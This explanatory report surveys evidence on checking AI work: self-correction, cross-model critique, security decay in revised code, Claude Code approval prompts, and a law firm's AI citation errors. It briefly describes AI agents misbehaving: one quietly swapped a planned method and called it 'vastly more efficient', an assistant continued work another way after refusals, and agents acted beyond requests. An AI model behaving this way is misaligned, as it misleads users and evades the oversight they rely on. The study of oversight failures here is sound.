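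In 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which one model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. This improved answers in some cases. The same year, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. In one of their tests, GPT-4 initially solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems, but only 183 after reviewing its own work.

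Reitich calculates from those totals that GPT-4 spoiled at least 8 right answers, and 17 if it fixed all nine that were wrong at the start. In a second version, the procedure used the answer key to leave right answers alone, and the score rose to 195 because GPT-4 fixed four answers and spoiled none. However, someone with an answer key has little need for the loop. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction worked where reliable outside feedback was available, and that nobody had shown it working on general tasks when a model was simply prompted to criticise itself.

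Newer models do better on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without outside help. One task was to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that every condition was met. A solution can be very hard to find, but checking one only requires substituting the values.

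The published tables give fixed and spoiled answers as shares of all questions. Dividing them by the number of answers that were wrong or right at the start gives c and b, shown here for two of the models:

| Task and model | Wrong answers fixed (c) | Right answers spoiled (b) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 75.6% → 93.6% |
| Logical formulas, DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 78.6% → 92.7% |
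| Multiple-choice reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 38% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning, DeepSeek V3.1 | 11% | 8% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Expert-level questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 77% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| Expert-level questions, DeepSeek V3.1 | 17% | 63% | 13.5% → 20.0% |

Revision changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 13.25% of all questions. But on the expert-level questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned about three-quarters of its initially right answers. Its score still rose because it had so few to lose. This looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes, and a user who happened to have a right answer would probably have lost it.

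A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, changed only 3.5% of its right answers to wrong ones on the multiple-choice reasoning questions. It corrected a quarter of its wrong answers, but it had few of them, and accuracy rose only from 84.0% to 85.1%, which could be chance. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that the errors stronger models still make are deeper and harder to correct, though it tested older models. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that refinement consistently improved models trained to reason, with smaller gains in longer chains.

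Stav and colleagues also had AI judges rate how easy it is to check answers to each type of reasoning question. Self-correction helped more on the types rated easier to check (ρ = 0.65). In the word game Codenames, where no clue is right or wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Even without an answer key, a user can notice when a model changes almost everything, which means it is not separating good work from bad. None of the tasks involved summaries or long reports, so how far the results apply to the manager's lease is uncertain.

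### When the criticism comes from another model

Help from a second model can make a model's answers much better or much worse, depending on which model is stronger. Reitich gave 500 arithmetic problems to two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, then had each solve them again after seeing the other's worked solutions.

| Who saw the other's solutions | Fixed | Spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
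| Mistral, the weaker model | 263 | 10 | 34.6% → 85.2% |
| Llama 3.2, the stronger model | 32 | 114 | 83.8% → 67.4% |

In another test, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already worked. It broke 28 of them when it was given only the task and the program, and 100 when it was also given helper material from Mistral. Both models are far weaker than current commercial ones, so the rates will not carry over, but the risk probably will, because a reviser that cannot tell good advice from bad will sometimes follow bad advice.

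### Code that gains flaws as it is revised

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with ten pieces of code in which tools and experts had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times under each of four instructions: make it faster, add features, make it more secure, or just improve it. Nobody reviewed the code between rounds. Samples averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Even requests for better security added vulnerabilities, though fewer than the other instructions did.

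*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) seems to contradict this. Over three rounds of reflection, the average share of secure outputs from five models rose from 70.7% to 79.4%, with most of the gain in the first one or two rounds. But nearly 30% of the outputs were insecure at the start, which left many flaws to fix. Shukla and colleagues began with code that had no known flaws, so revision could only keep it that way or make it worse. They also mostly asked for something other than security.

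The problem also occurs with models other than GPT-4o. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran 96 chains of ten revisions with GPT-4o, and 43.7% ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. The figure was between 4.2% and 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, but it includes only high and critical vulnerabilities, so it is not directly comparable with the GPT-4o result.

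An outside test after each round can miss problems that a revision introduces. Chen, Bian and colleagues ran a security scanner on GPT-5-Nano's code and rejected any revision that triggered new warnings. The scanner's count then never rose, but an AI reviewer found more hidden security problems than before in 20.8% of the chains, compared with 12.5% without the scanner. If those percentages are out of 96 chains, that is 20 against 12, which could easily be chance. Still, the scanner clearly missed some problems. In one case, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted the function that checked users' input, and the remaining code matched no known vulnerability pattern.

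The researchers' own design first lists the protective parts of the code. It rejects any revision that removes one, and if repeated attempts fail, it keeps the previous version. With this design, hidden problems increased in 2.1% of chains. That rate is low partly because the design completed only 77% of the requested changes.

Adding features can similarly break earlier work. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had coding agents extend their own programs over several steps. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test of the new features at 28.1% of the steps, but only 14.8% when the tests from earlier steps also counted. So in nearly half the cases where the new features worked, something older did not, though it may never have worked. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the programs at the start but did not slow their decline.

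### Three attempts at an economics problem

Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same open problem in economic theory three times, with a different kind of checking each time. A grade reflects both a student's ability and how easy the course is, so students can gain by choosing easy courses and instructors can attract students by marking generously. The problem was to design incentives that remove these temptations.

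| Run | Who checked | What the checking changed |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | The model itself, under strict rules for writing proofs | It noted some limits of its result, but nobody tested the proofs |
| Adversarial pair | OpenAI's Codex tried to refute each claim, Koren judged the objections, and simulations tested some results | Koren corrected three false claims |
| Project team | Separate AI agents proved, coded and reviewed | The reviewer narrowed one claim and rejected one part of the project |

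All three false claims came from the adversarial pair:

1. One method of adjusting grades was supposed to remove any gain from choosing an easy course in every sample. Codex built a small counterexample, and the claim survived only as a statement about averages.
2. The payments to instructors were supposed to add up to zero, so that the university would not have to subsidise them. Codex proved this impossible.
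3. Leaving a student's own data out of the adjustment was supposed to be necessary for the result about averages. The standard method already achieved it.

Two courses are enough to see why the second claim fails. In this design, each payment cancels the instructor's benefit from attracting students, then adds an amount that depends only on the other instructor's grades. After scaling, the payments can add up to zero only if

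**log s₁ + log s₂ = f(G₁) + g(G₂)**

for all grades. Here s₁ and s₂ are the two courses' shares of students, G₁ and G₂ are their average grades, and f and g can be any functions. Suppose each grade is either 0 or 1, and a course's share is proportional to eᴳ. If the grades are equal, each course gets half the students and the left side is −1.386. If they differ, the shares are 73% and 27%, and the left side is −1.627.

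The right side adds up to f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1) over the two cases with equal grades, and to the same sum over the two with unequal grades. The left side adds up to −2.77 for equal grades and −3.25 for unequal grades, so no such f and g exist. This check takes a few lines, but a reader of a polished proof might never think to try it.

Koren describes the findings as "demonstrations, not estimates". Catching three errors in one run doesn't establish an error rate or a catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors remain. The runs covered different parts of the problem, so their results may differ for reasons unrelated to the checking. Codex also raised false objections, which Koren sorted out alone and did not count. Even after the checking, Koren labels the paper's mathematics unverified.

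Koren's case shows that a second model can find serious errors in an argument that looked finished. It can't establish Koren's conclusion that outside verification matters more than the model's capability, because the same model did the main work in every run. Koren's rule of accepting an objection only after checking the algebra also guards against the harm that bad advice did in the arithmetic experiment.

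### Does a stricter check produce better work?

Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, tested whether stricter checks lead to better results. They fixed their criteria before collecting the main data. The experiment covered two tasks: scheduling factory orders, and deciding how much computing cars should hand over to roadside units. For each task, a small language model proposed 20 rules and a computer generated another 20 at random. The researchers filtered the same proposals with a weak, a standard and a strict check, then scored the best surviving rule from each set once on new data. They repeated this 100 times for each task.

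They predicted that the model's advantage over random rules would grow as the check became stricter. It did not:

| | Factory scheduling | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Model's advantage, weak check | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Model's advantage, standard check | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Model's advantage, strict check | +0.38 | +0.06 |
| Times the strict check changed the model's winning rule | 14 | 23 |
| Times the change improved the score | 10 | 1 |

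The increase for scheduling could be due to chance, while the fall for cars was statistically significant. In one of the car trials, the strict check raised a false alarm and rejected the best rule, which scored 0.524 on the new data. The next-best rule scored 0.

The experiment gives good reason to doubt that stricter checking always yields better work, but it does not show that strict checks are useless. It measured the model's lead over random rules, which can shrink because the random rules improve. For cars, the lead fell by 0.040, while the published figures imply that the model's winning rules got worse by about 0.016 on average, so more than half of the fall came from better random rules.

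The three checks also hardly differed. The weak and standard checks chose the same rule in 199 of 200 trials. On a set of random and deliberately altered test rules for cars, the strict check rejected 36.1% and the weak one 34.8%. The model had only half a billion parameters, and it did not revise its rules in response to the strict check. The result therefore concerns choosing among finished proposals, which is different from returning a summary with a specific complaint.

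### Checking by questioning the model

Many people criticise a draft by asking the chatbot about it. A question such as "Are you sure?" adds no evidence, so asking it is close to the self-review in which GPT-4 lost eight points out of 200. If the model changes its answer, the user has two answers and no better way to choose between them. If it repeats the answer, it may only be repeating the mistake.

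A leading question can make a wrong answer more likely. Koren cites a 2025 benchmark by Petrov and colleagues in which researchers gave models false theorems to prove. The best model tested produced a supposed proof about 29% of the time. A manager who asks "So we can leave with three months' notice, right?" may get a fluent argument for the wrong answer.

The model's account of its own progress can also mislead. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents carry out research projects, three of which failed. In one, a coding agent had completed only 1% of the planned training when it hit time limits. It replaced the proposed method with a simpler one, which it called "vastly more efficient". The new version might have run well, but it no longer tested the original idea. Someone following the conversation would have needed to check the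 plan to notice this.

A useful question adds information from outside the AI's answer or asks for something the user can look up. The manager could write, "The amendment at the back says six months. Which statements in the summary does that change?" Or they could ask for the exact clause and find it in the lease. In both cases the manager relies on the lease, however confident the reply sounds.

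### When to stop

These results suggest four rules for a refinement loop.

1. **Bring outside evidence to every round.** A failed test, a passage from the source or a specific objection from a person is a reason for another round. "Make it better" is not. If every criterion passes, the loop should end. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), small coding models that had to keep revising broke more programs than they fixed in nearly every round. When the loop stopped as soon as a program passed, extra rounds raised the number of problems solved.
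2. **Keep a log of changes.** It should record the complaint, the evidence and what changed. Trehan and Chopra added logs because their agents lost track of earlier decisions, and Koren recommends a running list of everything still unproven. For a document, software that marks the differences between two versions is safer than the model's description of what it changed.
3. **Set a limit in advance.** Two rounds is a reasonable default, since *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy generally levelled off after one or two. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that a threshold rule did better than a fixed number of rounds. That is worth copying where a trustworthy quality score exists, which is seldom the case for a lease summary. If the summary still fails after two rounds, the manager should correct it by hand.
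4. **Recheck the parts that had already passed.** After the AI corrects the notice period, the manager should check the end date and the penalty again, and restore the earlier wording if either is now wrong.

The fix-and-spoil model gives a rough estimate of the last rule's benefit. Suppose rechecking catches and reverses four out of five spoiled summaries, which lowers b from 0.05 to 0.01. After three rounds, 8.1% of the summaries are wrong instead of 14.3%, and the long-run error rate falls from 11.1% to 2.4%.

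## Approval prompts in a coding tool

The manager can recheck the whole lease summary after the last revision because a mistake in it does no harm until someone relies on it. A coding assistant, however, can do damage as soon as it acts. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer, from listing files to deleting them. Tools like this often ask the user to approve a command before running it.

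When Anthropic inserted a clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts, 86% of people approved it. This happened even though the prompts look like the strictest check in any of these cases, since a person sees each action before it happens. The most likely remedy is to ask less often and show more each time, although nobody has tested the two changes together.

### Why the prompt looks safe and how it weakens

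A typical prompt shows the command and waits for the user to click a button to allow or deny it. Like the pauses in surgery, the prompt comes just before a step that may be hard to undo.

A surgical team stops three times in an operation, but a coding assistant may ask for approval hundreds of times in a session. Nearly all the commands are routine, such as running a test or reading a file, so the user soon learns that "allow" is almost always the right answer. The prompt requires only a click, whereas forcing questions require thought and people tend to find them demanding.

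In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

### One dangerous command in each session

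Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that observed people's behaviour instead of asking them about it. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, but approving it did not run anything dangerous.

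Only 143 testers rejected the command, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval, about 12% to 16%). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's prompts for single commands. If the testers rejected safe commands about that often, a 5% catch rate late in a session would be hardly better than rejecting commands at random.

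### How far the result carries

Anthropic studied its own product and published the result to support a new default setting that removes most of these prompts, so a low human catch rate helped its case. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve every few steps won't keep them safe, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting attacks.

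The testers were also paid to finish sessions in a test environment, not working on their own projects, so they may have read less closely than someone who could lose a year of work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. It is unclear which effect was larger.

The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. It is unclear whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. If it came at a fixed time, the people who had already answered 50 prompts would mostly be those who clicked fastest.

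That alone could produce the whole decline. Suppose careful readers always catch 20% of dangerous commands and fast clickers always catch 5%, however long they have been working. If 80% of the people who met the command early were careful readers, the early catch rate would be

**0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%.**

If everyone who met it after 50 prompts was a fast clicker, the late rate would be 5% even though nobody had become less attentive. Habituation is still a plausible explanation, because studies of other warnings have found it, but a trial would have to randomise the timing to measure its size here.

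One dangerous command per session is probably far more than most users see. Real catch rates could be even lower, since people find it hard to watch for something that almost never happens. In three other studies, unwanted actions were much more common, and people caught more of them.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approved or denied commands against the clock, knowing that some were dangerous. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge requests from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Some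 of the assistant's actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Study | Share of requests that people should have rejected | Share of those they rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, shortest prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | About 66% |

The table can't prove that rarity is the cause, because the studies differ in too many ways. The pattern doesn't hold within the last three rows, and Yan's participants may have approved some of the extra actions because they liked them. Still, a test in which a third of the items are bad probably overstates how well a check would catch rare dangers. The same caution applies to the experiments on AI answers, where often a quarter to a half of the answers were wrong.

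Players of the game also blocked safe commands. For example, they blocked a command that deletes build output, which the computer can recreate, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

### Why people approve commands but reject plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single commands but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic. The company takes the first figure as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex, but a high approval rate isn't enough to establish that. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

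The contrast with plans is more informative, though it has several possible explanations. Plans are less frequent than prompts, so a user may read one plan before work starts and then answer dozens of prompts while trying to concentrate on something else. Objecting to a plan is also easy because there is no finished work to throw away.

A plan is usually more informative than a command, too, because it describes what the assistant intends to achieve, while a command often shows only a technical step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how tools present approval requests. Plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, while a single line of code, the most common type of prompt, gives very little.

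Even a skilled programmer can't judge some commands from the approval prompt alone. The most often missed threat in the game was running a project's "analyze" script, which 64.7% of players approved. The name sounds harmless, but the script sent data to an outside address. The log just above the prompt showed this, so having the information on the screen was not enough.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt helps. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw rows.

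One group of 20 people saw only a short description of each action. Another group saw the user's original instruction, the file's history and a sentence stating the combined effect, which in this case was that the attachment contained raw invoice rows.

| | Short description | Instruction, history and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests rejected | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Safe requests rejected | 8.3% | 14.2% |
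| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 33.2 s |

The fuller prompt raised the catch rate by about 31 percentage points, but it also doubled the time taken and led to some more false alarms. Most of the gain seems to come from the information rather than its arrangement. A third group, which saw the same facts as a plain log in time order, rejected 67.5% of the unsafe requests, and the difference between that and the fuller prompt's 75.8% could be due to chance. The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, so the study doesn't show whether the benefit would last over hundreds of prompts.

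People are also more likely to have preferences about a plan than about a request to read a file. Someone may reject a sound plan because they want a different design or forgot to mention a requirement. Some of the rejections may therefore have nothing to do with errors, so the 39% figure does not measure how often people catch them. When Ghosh and colleagues planted errors in AI plans, people who reviewed the plans still accepted some of the flawed work.

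Users who ask for a plan may also be the ones who want to review it closely. The usage data can't separate these explanations, because nobody assigned people to review plans or commands.

### What the prompts cost

The most obvious drawback of approval prompts is the time they take. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds approving or denying 18 actions, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, 100 prompts would take about 13 minutes, spread over the session as interruptions. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using a tool to work faster.

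Whether approval prompts are worth the time depends on how often commands are dangerous. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and people catch 13.6% of those, they must answer about 7,400 prompts to stop one, which takes about 16 hours at 8 seconds each. By the break-even rule, those 16 hours are worthwhile if the command would have wiped a customer database. If only one command in 100,000 is dangerous, stopping one takes about 1,600 hours. None of these studies measured how often commands are dangerous in practice.

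As approval prompts add up, people become habituated to them, and the time spent on them achieves less. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tracked people's responses to permission warnings over three weeks. People heeded the warnings substantially less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The true share is probably higher, since people may not notice their own inattention. People can also ignore prompts because they have too much to do. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), a study of alerts in medical software, distinguishes this from growing used to an alert.

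Changing the look of a prompt may slow habituation, but it doesn't help a user who has too many decisions to make. Showing prompts less often should help with both problems.

The prompts can also give false assurance. Yan compared three ways of controlling the assistant. Standing rules written in advance stopped about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than approving every action did, yet people who used them felt no less in control. Most of them had set their rules to "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted.

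A record that someone approved all 100 commands has the same weakness as the hospital audit that recorded two nurses for every dose. It shows that a check took place, but a manager who treats it as proof of safety may see no need for backups or tighter access rights. Refusing a request may also achieve less than it seems to. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding assistant, which then stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the assistant was still within the limits they had set.

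Finally, many users turn off the prompts, either entirely or for some commands. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. In all, 62% had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

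Suppose people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when prompted and none when the prompts are off. If dangerous commands are equally likely in both kinds of session, the overall catch rate falls to about 10%. A check that looks strict in the default settings may be mostly turned off on the machines where people do the most work.

Approving everything automatically is sometimes reasonable, for instance in an isolated copy of a project where nothing valuable can be lost. In usage data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even new users did this in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave the tool more freedom.

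*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the problem, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. Because these counts cover only reported problems, they don't show how often automatic approval leads to problems.

### How people work around friction

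People also adapt to friction they can't switch off. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot, with no AI, and with six chatbots that each made something harder. After each paragraph, participants rated on a five-point scale how strongly they felt the writing was their own.

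| What made the chatbot harder to use | Rise in sense of ownership, compared with the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|
| It only asked questions | 2.25 |
| It required a prompt of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many words as the user wrote | 1.92 |
| It replied with one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| It hid the reply again after 15 seconds | 1.21 |
| It asked for the user's own tentative answer first | 1.04 |
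| It showed the reply only while the user held down four keys | 1.00 |

All six raised workload, frustration and writing time. The ordinary chatbot took 3.15 minutes on average, and the 20-word rule more than doubled that. Every version with friction took longer on average than writing without AI. But most of them helped people remember what they had written. The version that only asked questions helped most, raising the average recall score from 0.38 to 0.78 out of 1.

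Asking for the user's own answer first was the exception, as it did not significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that once people had contributed an idea, they could still adopt the chatbot's finished text without working through it. Making users think once may not make them think about what follows, and a single approval at the start of a long task carries the same risk.

The participants adapted by splitting one request into several smaller ones, putting their own ideas into the conversation earlier, or asking for replies short enough to read before the text disappeared. Some also got round the rules. To meet the 20-word minimum, one person padded the prompt with repeated letters, and another pasted in text that the chatbot had written earlier.

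The first two changes kept people involved in the writing, while padding met the software's requirement without adding any thought. Similarly, a person can click "allow" without reading the prompt. The study did not test whether any of the designs helped people catch errors, so it is better evidence of friction's drawbacks than of its value as a check.

People react very differently to obstacles in an AI tool. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) gave six designers an AI tool for generating ideas, first in its normal form and then with three obstacles. The first hid every second word, the second revealed the text slowly, and the third made the tool describe its ideas in cryptic metaphors.

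Three of the designers treated the obstacles mostly as a puzzle or a chance to think. A fourth hardly noticed the missing words, because she already scanned AI text for keywords. The other two resisted. One of them found every obstacle "just annoying", and copied the AI's ideas word for word when there were no obstacles.

Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that the people who most need friction may be the least willing to accept it. Their study had only six participants, so this is still a hypothesis. Everyone also met the obstacles in the same order, so one designer may have given up on the metaphors because the earlier tasks had tired them. The tool was meant to encourage new ideas, and people may well accept more delay before deleting a database than while brainstorming.

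Kocaballi and colleagues recommend letting users opt out of friction, since people abandon tools that force it on them. If the pattern holds, this is a problem for designers of approval prompts, because the users who approve everything are also the most likely to opt out. A tool could let people turn off routine prompts but keep them for a short list of actions that are hard to undo.

### Ten minutes of attention

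Suppose an engineer asks a coding assistant to move a shop's customer records to a new database. The job takes 100 commands, and the engineer can give 10 minutes to checking them. Approving every command leaves 6 seconds for each. If the tool asks about only five decisions, there are two minutes for each:

1. Is the plan right, including which records to move?
2. May a copy of the customer data leave the firm's own machines?
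3. Who will have access to the new database?
4. Is the new database complete enough for the live shop to start using it?
5. May the assistant delete the old one?

A person can recognise a familiar command in six seconds, and can open the backup or count the records in both databases in two minutes. People spent 33 seconds on Hossain and colleagues' fuller prompt. At that rate, checking all 100 commands would take 55 minutes, and 10 minutes would cover only 18.

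The danger of asking about five decisions is that the harmful action may be somewhere else. Let q be the chance that it falls among the five, and r the chance that the engineer catches it there. If the catch rate for 100 quick prompts is the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment, the five decisions catch more when

**q·r > 0.136.**

If r is 0.758, the catch rate for the fuller prompt, q needs to be only 18%. That rate is probably too high, because half the requests in that study were unsafe. If r is 0.4, q must be at least 34%. If a tool put 80% of harmful actions among the five and the engineer caught half of those, 40% of all harmful actions would be stopped.

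Choosing the five is hard. Deleting a database is an obvious candidate, but running a script called "analyze" is not. The choice should depend on what an action can affect and whether anyone can reverse it, because a script with a harmless name can still do damage. Salerno and colleagues similarly suggest that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, and that irreversible ones should get stronger warnings or an extra confirmation.

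The other 95 commands still need some protection. The engineer can have the assistant work on a copy of the data, without the password to the live database, and keep a backup that the assistant can't reach. If one of the 95 commands then damages the data, the engineer loses only the time it takes to restore the copy. If the assistant can reach the live records from the start, cutting the prompts to five removes a weak check without replacing it.

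## A law firm whose checking rules were not followed

A rule in an office manual is easier to forget when someone is rushing to finish a document than an approval prompt that appears on the screen before a command runs. In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told a judge that one of its motions contained errors made by AI, although its own rules required lawyers to check everything an AI tool produced.

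Many courts now make lawyers promise they have checked AI-assisted text, but there seems to be no evidence that these promises reduce errors. A table that links each citation to the page someone opened looks more useful because another person can inspect it, though nobody seems to have tested that either.

### Nine days in April

The firm represented liquidators from the British Virgin Islands who were trying to secure the assets of Prince Global Holdings and related companies. On 9 April it filed an emergency motion in the US bankruptcy court in Manhattan, asking the court to grant some of the relief before the other side was notified.

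Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found errors in the motion. Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, learned of the errors on the evening of Thursday 16 April. He called Boies Schiller on Friday to thank its lawyers and apologise, and wrote to the judge on Saturday.

In that letter, Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), Dietderich admitted that the firm's AI policies "were not followed". A separate review of legal citations also missed the AI errors, along with other errors that seemed at least partly human. Dietderich did not name the AI tool or explain why the checks failed, so any account of the cause is partly guesswork.

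The schedule attached to the letter corrects 42 paragraphs or footnotes, 21 in the emergency motion and 21 in five other filings. (ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* gives the New York Times's count as about three dozen errors.) The corrections to the motion include several kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong reference | The citation of a bankruptcy decision called *Soundview* had the wrong volume, page and year |
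| Wrong quotation | The motion quoted a court as saying that the defendants had "obscured the disposition of estate assets". The correction quotes different words |
| Wrong account of a ruling | The motion described a court as granting discovery. The correction says the court found that service of a subpoena was proper |
| Wrong account of a statute | The motion cited a section of the Bankruptcy Code as allowing relief without notice to the other side. The correction deletes this |

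The last error could have been serious, because the motion asked in part for relief without notice. Most corrections to the motion keep the case and change its reference, page or wording, so checking that each case exists would probably have missed many of the errors.

Dietderich said the errors in the other five filings were mostly clerical and did not come from AI. If so, half of the corrected passages were in documents with no AI errors, which suggests that the firm's ordinary review was also missing mistakes.

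### Three failures

**Someone skipped the first check, or did not finish it.** The firm had told its lawyers in the office manual to "independently check all answers, case citations, and other information" from an AI program, and in training to "trust nothing and verify everything". More training would help someone who did not know the rule, but the person who prepared this motion may well have known it.

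The reviewers who did the second check missed the errors, perhaps because they were short of time or assumed that someone had already opened the cases. The firm has not said how many other errors they caught, so nobody can calculate the review's catch rate.

The firm tracked whether lawyers had completed two training modules, and gave no one access to its AI tools until they had. Dietderich described no similar barrier for the check itself, so a lawyer could apparently still file the motion without completing it.

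Suppose the first check catches 80% of errors when someone does it, the second catches half of the rest, and lawyers skip the first check on one filing in five. Then 18% of errors reach the court. If the firm's filing system made it impossible to skip the first check, 10% would. But if lawyers ticked a box without checking on the filings where they would have skipped it, the figure would stay at 18%.

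### What courts require

Lawyers in US federal courts already vouch for a document when they sign it. The court that received this motion also has a rule on AI that requires lawyers to "review and verify any computer-generated content", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). Dietderich cited that rule in his apology. The errors reached the court despite its rule, the firm's policy and a second review.

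Other courts have added requirements of their own:

- New York's state courts have let lawyers use AI without disclosing it since 1 June 2026, but require them to verify the result independently, as LexBlog's *NY New Rules Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2026) explains.
- Since 15 June 2026, Florida has required lawyers to certify that the cases they cite exist and that they have described them accurately, Claims Journal (2026) reports.
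- A standing order in the Northern District of Georgia (2025) requires anyone who used AI to name the tool and certify "under penalty of perjury" that they reviewed the document.
- Judge John Cronan, of the federal district court in Manhattan, requires lawyers who used AI to describe in detail the steps they took to verify the legal authorities and facts.

Of these four, only Judge Cronan's rule requires lawyers to say how they checked. Another federal judge requires lawyers to keep records of all their prompts, according to Yeary (2026). Those records show what a lawyer asked the AI, but not whether the lawyer opened the cases.

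Some judges doubt that extra rules are needed. One in Illinois withdrew his AI order after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, as Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports.

Courts also punish lawyers after the fact. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely known case of this kind. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, found 158 US cases involving lawyers in which a court had ordered a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, including fee awards. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports that clients can suffer too: in February 2026 a federal judge ruled against a company because its lawyer had repeatedly filed false citations. We know of no sanction against Sullivan & Cromwell.

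### Does certification reduce errors?

No study seems to have measured this. The closest evidence comes from Canada, where the Federal Court has required people to declare AI-generated content in their filings since late 2023. Only "three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 included a declaration, according to CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. Law360 Canada's *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* reports the court's chief justice as saying that more than half the room raise their hands when conference speakers ask who uses AI. A show of hands doesn't measure how many filings contain AI-generated content, but the gap is so large that many people probably ignored the rule or had never heard of it.

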